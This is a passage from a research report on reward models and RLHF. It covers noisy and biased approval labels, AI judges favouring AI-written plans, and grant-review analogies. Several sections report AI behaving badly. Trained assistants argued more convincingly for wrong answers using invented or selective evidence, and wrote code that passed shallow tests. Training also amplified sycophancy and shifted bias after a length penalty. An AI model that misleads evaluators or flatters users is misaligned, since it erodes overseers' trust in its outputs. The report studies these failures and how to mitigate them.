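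A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also had difficulty with AI safety research proposals. It agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. The estimated agreement between researchers was 77%, but they had discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test used only labels given with strong confidence. Both steps raise agreement, so 77% is not comparable with the 57% implied by independent grant reviews.

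All these models worked from instructions, so their results show how well existing AI systems predict what experts will approve of. They don't test whether training on many noisy judgments averages out the noise.

### Models trained on journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) come closer to such a test in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They trained models on which journals published which articles, a record that already combines many people's judgments.

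The researchers sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers by standing. They then reduced each article to a short pitch that gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, journal and authors. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on examples) to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. The test articles all appeared after June 2025. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

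In management, the team also recruited people to judge the same 120 pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 prompted AI models, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

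The editors and board members barely agreed on the exact tier (kappa 0.047), yet a small model trained on 4,479 examples predicted it far better than their majority vote. So low agreement among people does not necessarily limit a model trained on a large record of decisions.

The experts' majority vote was noisy, since only about three experts rated each pitch and the figure excludes 31 ties. But more experts might not have helped much. The junior researchers gave each pitch about 21 ratings, and their majority vote was no more accurate.

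Some of the model's advantage comes from the format of the test. The model was trained on thousands of examples of where each tier begins and ends, while the experts had to guess. The experts agreed more on the order of the pitches than on exact tiers (Krippendorff's alpha 0.307), which suggests that they drew the boundaries in different places. The prompted AI models had a similar problem, and six of the 11 never used the lowest tier. When the researchers asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, up from 76.0% before fine-tuning. Three prompted models were right 74.0% to 78.7% of the time. Training still helped, but much less than the four-tier results suggest.

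Gong and colleagues describe journal tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of merit. They warn that their models may learn journals' preferences for incremental research and dominant approaches. In the score equation, these preferences are part of b, and a model that predicted tiers perfectly would have learned all of them.

The models might also have learned superficial cues, such as which topics leading journals like. Gong and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that models scored close to chance before fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because a model may need training to learn which cues matter. Their other tests are more informative:

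- When they shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model seems to have relied heavily on details of the longer format.
- Models trained on management articles averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields.
- A model trained on management articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on the new articles, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones. It predicted the top tier about 50% too often, possibly because standards had risen.

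Much of what the models learned therefore seems specific to one field and period and, for the smaller model, to one format. A developer who trains a reward model on one kind of task should expect similar losses on other kinds.

The fine-tuned models were also more confident when they were right, averaging 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. But they were predicting the journal's tier, so a model could be very confident, and correct, that a top journal would publish an idea that later failed.

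### Biases in finished reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for biases of this kind. Four were recent models with strong results on a standard benchmark, and the fifth was an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. Most of the tests are controlled edits. Unlike grant proposals, the test questions have known answers, so the researchers could check whether a reward model ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

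To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution (about 184 words on average), a correct one (about 171) and a padded version of the correct one (about 477). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. The DeBERTa model favoured the padded solutions, although it did no better than chance at telling right from wrong when lengths were similar. Several newer models penalised the padding, so a short wrong solution could score higher than a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and may have overcorrected.

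To test how reward models treat confidence, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should prefer a correct answer without the hedge and a wrong answer with it. All five models preferred the wrong answer without it. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training an assistant on such rewards would encourage it to sound certain when it is wrong.

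To test for agreement with the user, they kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it between 24% and 63% of the time. DeBERTa had the highest rate, but it chose the right answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggested it, so some of its errors may come from changing the prompt at all rather than from a tendency to agree. The second-highest rate, 58%, came from a recent model that almost always chose the right answer when the user suggested it.

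The evidence on style is less direct. The researchers measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of a particular language model's writing, compared with other models' writing, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, and each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Fein and colleagues interpret these correlations as rewards for familiar styles. But the test doesn't hold quality constant, so answers in one language model's style might get higher rewards because that model gives better answers.

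The team also tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, before converting it to a score. Subtracting the average h for concise answers from the average for padded ones, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction p that represents length. The correction removes that direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections reduced the bias against hedging in all five models and the effect of an answer's position in three of them.

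The correction failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. Users are often right, so agreement is evidence of quality as well as a source of bias. When q and b depend on the same feature of the text, removing the bias also removes information about quality.

### How bias passes from labels to models

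Testing a finished reward model can't show whether its biases came from the labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) investigated this by adding a bias to the labels.

In their task, an assistant recommends one of two occupations to someone whose name and pronouns suggest a gender. Most workers in one occupation are women, and most in the other are men. The researchers took preference labels for pairs of recommendations and, with a set probability, flipped each label that went against the gender stereotype. They trained reward models on these labels, used the reward models to choose the best answers, and fine-tuned assistants on those answers.

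With ordinary reward models, the assistant followed the stereotype more often as more labels were flipped. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the biased training. The score equation predicts this, because flips that always go in one direction don't average out.

The team also trained reward models that could use only a fixed set of criteria. An AI system scored each answer on 89 criteria, selected from 329 based on Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores. The share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed with these reward models, however many labels the researchers flipped. One criterion measured whether an assistant treated similar people differently, but none measured which gender benefited, so the reward models had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

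Restricting a model to listed criteria provides this protection, but it also prevents the model from learning any aspect of quality that the list omits. The model may still learn a bias indirectly if a listed criterion correlates with that bias.

The weights are at least easy to inspect. When the researchers fitted them to preferences from Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, even though the model had ranked answers under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for a second model's preferences and negative for a third's. After the researchers changed the weight to a penalty, the trained assistants' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

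### AI judges and AI-written proposals

Labels from AI judges can contain biases that human evaluators don't share. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, compared AI and human judges on 32 one-page research plans. For each of eight projects, a researcher who worked on the topic wrote one plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four physicists and two newer AI models scored all the plans from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

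| Judge | AI-written plans | Human-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

The AI judges gave human-written plans about the same scores as the human reviewers did, but scored AI-written plans almost a point higher. They favoured the AI-written plans in all eight projects, while the human reviewers favoured the human-written plan in five. The AI judges' preference was especially strong on clarity and structure, where they gave AI-written plans nearly full marks. It was weakest on whether the methods suited the scientific goal.

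Both AI judges also correctly identified the origin of all 32 plans. Knowing the origin doesn't seem to explain the scores, because the gap remained when the researchers asked for scores before asking who had written each plan. Claude did not favour its own plans. Both judges gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, and ChatGPT's scores for those plans weren't far enough above Claude's to suggest that it favoured its own. The judges therefore seem to prefer features that AI-written plans share.

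Nobody carried out the projects, so the AI judges might have responded to real strengths that the physicists missed. The sample is also small, and the reviewers were among the paper's authors. Even so, the two AI judges' close agreement is no reason to trust them more than the human reviewers, since they may both favor AI-style writing. If they do, a reward model trained on their labels would learn to reward that style.

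### Modelling each person's taste

So far, this report has treated e as noise to average out. Some researchers think instead that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in what people value, so a model should learn each person's taste. The repeated grant reviews described earlier support part of this view, since much of the disagreement lasted.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters. The raters, two PhD researchers and three AI models, had all rated the same 2,000 AI-generated research ideas. The team then tested how often each reward model put two ideas in the same order as a given rater.

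Each rater's own model predicted their ratings most accurately, but for the two people, the advantage was modest. The first researcher's model ordered 76.6% of pairs as that researcher did, and the second researcher's model did so for 74.7%. For the second researcher's ratings, their own model was right on 80.0% of pairs and the first researcher's model on 74.6%. The other person's model therefore achieved 93% of the own model's improvement over guessing for the first researcher, and 82% for the second. Most of what the models could predict about either person was common to both, though two people are far too few to show that this is typical.

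Reward models trained on the AI ratings did much worse, at 54% to 67% for the first researcher and 46% to 62% for the second. These models also received a literature review, unlike the models trained on human ratings, so the difference in raters may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason for caution about substituting AI ratings for a particular person's judgment.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn taste from much less data. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals for training and another 10 for testing. The system started with a general model of which proposals researchers prefer, then adjusted the weight on criteria such as novelty and generality for each person. It could also add personal rules that applied only to certain kinds of proposal.

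The general model scored 0.680 on a measure that gives more weight to confident choices and counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the same proposal whichever is shown first. Adjusting the weights gave 0.679, and adding personal rules gave 0.693. With 70 test pairs, the gain from adding rules is about one pair, which could easily be chance. But the researchers' preferences did differ, since two of them made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. Fifteen comparisons may be too few to learn such differences reliably.

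With more data, a personal model could predict one person's approval much better than a general model can. In the worked example, idiosyncratic variation makes up 77% of the variance in one reviewer's scores. The table compares perfect versions of the two models, assuming that half of this variation is lasting taste unrelated to quality.

| Model | Matches that reviewer's choice | Picks the better proposal |
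|---|---|---|
| General model of average approval | 66% | 75% |
| Personal model of one reviewer | 79% | 64% |

The personal model predicts held-out labels better but quality worse, because it also learns the reviewer's personal preferences. If the reviewer has special expertise, some of their lasting difference from other reviewers will be knowledge the others lack, so the personal model will lose less accuracy on quality and may even gain some.

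Whether to use a personal model depends on what the user wants. A researcher choosing what to work on for the next three years has good reason to want suggestions that match their interests. Someone insulating a house needs the walls to stay dry, and a model of their taste could make a plan more appealing without making it better at keeping out damp.

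## Estimating what happens when outputs are optimised for approval

Developers can use a reward model to show the user whichever of an assistant's several answers has the highest predicted approval, or they can train the assistant until its ordinary answers score highly. A funder does the first when it chooses among the proposals it has received. Applicants do something like the second when they learn what reviewers like and write their next proposals accordingly.

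### Picking the best of several answers

Suppose an assistant writes 16 answers to a question and the reward model picks one. If predicted approval is normally distributed, the top answer will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on approval. If quality is also normally distributed and correlates with approval at ρ, the expected gain in quality is

$$\text{gain in quality} = \rho \times \text{gain in approval}$$

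with each gain in its own standard deviations. In the earlier example where quality and shared bias each made up half of the shared variance, a perfect predictor of approval correlated with quality at 0.71. The best of 16 then gains about 1.25 standard deviations of quality. It also gains 1.25 standard deviations of bias, because the reward model responds equally to both.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in approval | Gain in quality if ρ = 0.71 | Gain in quality if ρ = 0.32 |
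|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.02 |

Selection therefore improves quality on average whenever the correlation is positive, though with diminishing returns. At a correlation of 0.71, the highest-scoring of 16 answers still has a 1 in 17 chance of being worse than the average answer.

The same arithmetic applies to grants. With an illustrative correlation of 0.19 between NIH scores and later citations, funding the top-scoring 17.4% of applications instead of a random 17.4% would raise average later citations by about 0.28 standard deviations, which is a modest gain.

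These figures depend on approval predicting quality as well among the highest-scoring answers as elsewhere. If the reward model occasionally makes very large errors, a few bad answers will get extremely high scores, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

### From selection to training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealised description of RLHF. If an answer y has reward r(y), its probability after training is

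$$p_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here β is the strength of optimisation, which is lower when developers impose a larger penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In this description, training resembles selection because it makes high-reward answers more common and low-reward answers rarer. If rewards and quality were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.71, quality would still rise by 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of reward.

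Training can go much further than selection. An answer five standard deviations above the mean on approval occurs about once in 3.5 million samples. Picking the best of 16 samples will almost never find one, but a heavily trained assistant might write such answers routinely. Evaluators will have judged few such answers, if any, so a correlation measured on ordinary answers is a poor guide to their quality.

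### Why effort moves to presentation

People who write for evaluators can also change how they divide their effort. Suppose an applicant has 10 hours to improve a proposal. Spending h hours on substance adds √h points of quality, and h hours on presentation adds √h points of presentation. Reviewers' approval is the sum of the two, so the applicant maximises approval by spending five hours on each.

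Suppose a writing tool doubles the presentation points the applicant gets from any amount of time. The table shows two ways to use it.

| | Hours on substance | Hours on presentation | Quality | Presentation | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| With the tool, maximising approval | 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 5.66 | 7.07 |
| With the tool, keeping presentation the same | 8.75 | 1.25 | 2.96 | 2.24 | 5.19 |

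An applicant who maximises approval moves three hours from substance to presentation. Approval rises by 58% and quality falls by 37%. If reviewers gave no credit for presentation beyond the old level, the applicant would do best by spending the saved time on substance, and quality would rise by 32%. Reducing the time presentation takes can therefore raise or lower quality, depending on what evaluators reward.

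The change also weakens the correlation between approval and quality. Suppose proposals otherwise vary independently in quality and presentation, each with a standard deviation of one point, so approval correlates with quality at 0.71. If half the applicants use the tool to maximise approval, the correlation across all proposals falls to 0.22. A proposal written with the tool would outscore one written without it 90% of the time but would be better only 28% of the time.

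Once every applicant uses the tool this way, the correlation returns to 0.71 because all the proposals have shifted by the same amount, but the average proposal is worse than before. Developers who check only the correlation would miss this loss, so they also need to measure average quality.

The RLHF formula has a similar effect on an AI assistant, even though the assistant has no hours to divide. If quality and presentation vary independently among the starting model's answers, training raises each in proportion to its variance. If presentation has twice the standard deviation of quality, it rises by four times as many points. Quality still rises, because improving presentation doesn't reduce it. Quality could fall if the two were negatively correlated, for instance if the most confident answers left out important doubts.

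### How grant applicants have adapted

Adding promotional adjectives is one of the easiest changes an applicant can make. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, analysed the abstracts of 901,717 NIH-funded projects from 1985 to 2020. They classed 139 adjectives as promotional, and 130 of these became more common. "Novel" had the largest absolute increase. The share of abstracts with at least one of the 139 rose from 72% to 97%. Adjectives as a whole became no more common, so promotional ones seem to have replaced others. The net increase was about three promotional adjectives per abstract of average length.

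Applicants may have learned to use promotional language because of its link to funding, described earlier. But the data cover only successful applications, so they can't show whether applicants in general changed their writing or reviewers increasingly chose those who wrote this way. By 2022, NIH was also asking reviewers to score significance and innovation, so applicants may have been using the funder's vocabulary.

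The figure of 130 out of 139 probably overstates how widespread the trend is. Millar and colleagues considered only adjectives whose frequency had changed significantly, and judged whether each was promotional by how applicants used it in 2020. This favours words that were fashionable in 2020 over promotional words that had gone out of use.

AI writing tools have since made polished text much easier to produce. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied about 2.1 million preprints and used word patterns in abstracts to estimate which authors had used AI. After authors' first detected use, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the preprint server. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. The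 same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

This resembles the falling correlation in the effort example, except that quality here is measured by the approval of reviewers, who apparently weren't won over by complex prose. The result shows that a shortcut has stopped working, but it doesn't show that expert review has stopped working or that AI made the papers worse. Authors may rely on AI most when they have a weak paper or little time, and heavier use tends to make prose more complex.

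Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained about 5,700 proposals, including rejected ones, that two large US universities had submitted to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for projects starting between 2021 and 2025. They also used about 131,000 public awards. For each abstract, they estimated the share of sentences that AI had modified. They then compared proposals by the same investigator, controlling for year, field and funding amount.

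Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of NIH funding. For a proposal with a 20% chance, that would mean a 24% chance, or an increase of about 26% in the odds. AI use was not significantly associated with funding at NSF.

At both agencies, heavier AI use was associated with abstracts more similar to the previous year's awards. Among funded projects, those with heavier AI use were about 4 percentile points less distinctive at NIH and 5 at NSF. At NIH, they also produced about 5% more papers, but not significantly more papers in the most-cited 5%. The citation data end in November 2025, less than three years after the earliest of these grants began, so it is too early to judge the papers' influence.

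The difference between the agencies is uncertain. The proposal data include 4,100 applications to NIH but only 1,600 to NSF, so the team could have missed a similar effect at NSF. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), the difference persisted when the team looked only at biomedical research. That makes subject matter a less likely explanation, but the NSF sample in that comparison is even smaller.

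These data also cannot show that AI use caused the higher success rate. Comparing proposals from the same investigator controls for lasting differences in ability, but not for differences between that person's projects. An investigator might use AI more for a routine follow-up study, which would resemble earlier awards and might have had a better chance even without AI. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says the team can only speculate about why these proposals did better at NIH.

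The fall in distinctiveness also has more than one possible explanation. The team measured it from the text of abstracts, so AI might have made the wording more familiar without making the ideas less original. By 2024 and 2025, many of the previous year's awards would also have had AI-assisted abstracts, which could make new AI-assisted abstracts look more similar to them. The study has no data on reviewers' scores or how applicants spent their time, so it can't test whether effort moved from substance to presentation.

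### Higher approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that RLHF can raise human approval without raising correctness. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, an assistant chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

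The team trained the question-answering assistant separately with two reward models. One was trained on human judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

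Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people judged answers to 250 questions, and had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged programs written for 250 programming problems, and had ten minutes for each program and could run the code.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
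|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The last column covers only cases where the assistant was wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

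Evaluators' comments suggest how the wrong answers became more convincing. The trained assistant argued more consistently and presented invented or selective evidence more convincingly. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators did not seem to make less effort. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, and they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the assistant was trained.

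In a comparison run, the team replaced the reward with true correctness and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the 250 items for each task. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than before, so the training procedure could improve the work when the reward measured the right thing. Yet approval rose only slightly or even fell, which shows that it can fail to reflect a real improvement as well as suggest a false one. In the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on how well the assistant explained itself, and evaluators often remained unsure about its answers.

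Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the setup made this failure unusually likely. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage. The assistant saw only the passage's opening, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. Neither could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the assistant could still learn to argue persuasively.

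The critics then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had the assistant reason before answering. With the general reward model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their report on ICLR Blogposts, they say they did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the task-specific reward. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but would be surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

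*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team defending the design. They argue that many developers shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

The human measurements are still informative, because people who had the passage did accept more wrong answers. But the question-answering results are weak evidence about RLHF in general, because they show what can happen when the assistant and reward model lack the information that decides the answer. Plans and advice, such as the house insulation plan, can easily have the same problem, which is why hindsight labels (judgments made once the results are known) might help.

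### How training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues explain how a small bias in rewards can become a large bias in behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the assistant's answer either agrees with it or corrects it. If all agreeing answers get the same reward and all correcting answers get another, the RLHF formula gives

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

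where Δ is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. Suppose the assistant agrees 30% of the time before training and agreeing earns 0.5 more. With β = 1, the rate rises to 41%, and with β = 4, it rises to 76%. If correcting earns 0.5 more instead, the same training reduces the rate to 21% and 5%.

The starting rate matters too. An assistant that initially agreed with the false belief 1% of the time would agree only 7% of the time even at β = 4. A model that is confident of the facts before RLHF is therefore harder to make sycophantic.

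Real rewards vary among agreeing answers and among correcting answers. Whether optimisation raises or lowers sycophancy depends on the average reward of each group when optimisation is weak, but more on each group's highest-scoring answers when it is strong. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards could therefore raise sycophancy under strong optimisation, even if correcting answers score better on average.

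To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed had a higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then used a reward model to choose the best of several answers from an assistant. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement earned higher rewards and fell on the others. Choosing the answer with the highest reward nearly guarantees this pattern, so how often agreement earned higher rewards is more informative. But that figure comes from answers the researchers had instructed a model to write, and an assistant's natural answers might differ.

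The bias in rewards can also differ from what a count of evaluators' choices suggests. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, the average reward gap between the agreeing answer and the correction equals the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the correction gets a slightly higher reward on average, even though most evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Developers should check the rewards directly rather than infer their bias from the count.

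Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the simple example, a penalty equal to Δ would keep the rate of agreement at 30%. They prove that the right penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the result of RLHF as little as possible, but they have not tested how well this preserves the assistant's other abilities. The method also requires software that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs. If the software could not tell false beliefs from true ones, the penalty would discourage agreement with users who are right, as happened with the correction that Fein and colleagues tested.

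### When correcting one bias increases another

When a penalty removes one way of earning reward, training may lead the model to use others more. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small language model with a penalty for long answers. They used three penalty strengths and repeated each run four times.

The average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) with no penalty to 170 with the strongest one. But the assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less well whether it was right (AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

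Without the penalty, RLHF left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation shifted from length to confidence. This is plausible, since hedges take up words and reward models gave hedged answers lower scores in the earlier tests by Fein and colleagues. However, shorter answers leave less room to work through a question. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and both may have contributed to the loss of accuracy.

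A developer who checked only length would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. This is because the trained assistant will write different answers, which depend partly on the starting model. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

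One of the retested corrections reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of prompts. Within individual prompts, however, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. The correlation within a prompt matters more for optimisation, because the reward model is used to compare answers to the same question.

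The researchers recommend using the corrected reward model to select answers or briefly train an assistant, starting from at least two different models. Developers should then measure correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy. This can reveal a shift towards any bias on the list, but not towards one that nobody thought to measure.

A funder that banned promotional adjectives would need a similar check, because applicants might spend the saved effort on more impressive figures rather than on the research plan.

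### When optimisation improves quality

The mathematics that Shapira and colleagues use to analyse sycophancy applies to any property of an answer, including quality. Weak optimisation raises quality if reward and quality are positively correlated among the answers the assistant currently gives to the same prompt. A correlation across different prompts is not enough, because a reward model might give high scores to answers to easy questions, which are usually correct, yet give similar scores to good and bad answers to the same hard question.

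The experiments suggest that this correlation is likely to be positive when the assistant has the information it needs to improve and the reward model has the information it needs to detect the improvement, as in the critics' version of the question-answering task. The prompts where rewards favoured correction show that even a learned reward can reduce sycophancy. The correlation is also more likely to be positive when better presentation makes the substance easier to check, as when a clear layout exposes a missing step in an insulation plan.

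The correlation may weaken as answers become more unusual, so stronger optimisation needs further measurement. Developers can have the reward model choose from 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers and measure the quality of the answers it picks. If the correlation stays at 0.71, quality should rise by about 0.4 standard deviations between 16 answers and 64. With an accurate measure of quality, about 60 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. If quality levels off or falls while predicted approval keeps rising, further optimisation is mostly selecting for something other than quality.

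Passing this test doesn't guarantee that training will work equally well, since training can produce answers that would hardly ever appear among 64 samples. Developers therefore need to save several versions of the assistant during training and measure the quality of each version's answers.

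## Choosing between judgments made before and after the outcome

To compare the quality of saved versions of an assistant, developers need labels that reflect it. Evaluators can give such labels for some tasks as soon as they see an answer, but for others they can only forecast how the answer will turn out.

| AI task | What an evaluator can check at once | What appears only later | How far grant evidence applies |
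|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Whether the program passes | Failures on cases the tests don't cover | Little |
| Factual answers | Whether a source supports the claim | Usually little | Little |
| Advice | Whether the reasoning is sound and fits the situation | Whether it worked for the person who followed it | Directly |
| Research plans | Whether the question matters and the design makes sense | What the research finds | Most directly |

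Grant reviewers also have to forecast, so their track record is most relevant to advice and research plans. A task's place in the table depends partly on how much time and information the evaluator has. For example, a factual question becomes more like advice if checking the source takes an hour and the evaluator has only three minutes.

Even for research plans, AI feedback differs from grant review in ways that could change the findings. Grant reviewers are scientists in the field, while many AI labelers have no special knowledge of the topic. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, scores from reviewers close to the topic predicted results better, so lay judgments of research plans may predict results less well than grant scores do. But noise matters less for a reward model trained on thousands of labels than for a funder with about three scores per proposal.

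A grant proposal is also a promise by the people who will do the work. Reviewers can consider the applicants' record, and the applicants can repair a weak design before they start. An evaluator who reads an AI's insulation plan knows nothing about the builder, who may follow the plan exactly, mistakes included. The correlations from grant research may therefore not hold for a developer's own task.

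### Research ideas before and after execution

The closest direct test for AI used research ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored all of them as written proposals.

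Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced it. The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores before and after execution, on a scale of 1 to 10.

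| Measure | Expert ideas | Change | AI ideas | Change | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures (p from 0.001 to 0.025). Overall, the AI ideas went from 0.79 points ahead to 0.56 points behind. With only 43 projects, the final 0.56-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.175). The evidence for the larger fall is stronger because comparing each idea with itself removes the effect of large differences in quality between ideas.

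A reward model trained on the first set of scores would have learned to score the AI ideas higher. If the later scores are closer to the truth, the first reviewers shared a bias that overrated AI ideas by about 1.35 points relative to experts' ideas, and more reviews would not have removed it.

The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Before execution, many of them assumed that the method would work, and one said that a paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the results. They also noticed problems that had not been apparent in the proposals, such as weak comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements.

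Changes to the ideas explain little of the gap. Six AI ideas called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money, but the conclusions held when Si and colleagues left out those six. Reviewers also gave both groups similar scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. However, researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 versus 113 on average), which could be a cause or a consequence of the weaker results.

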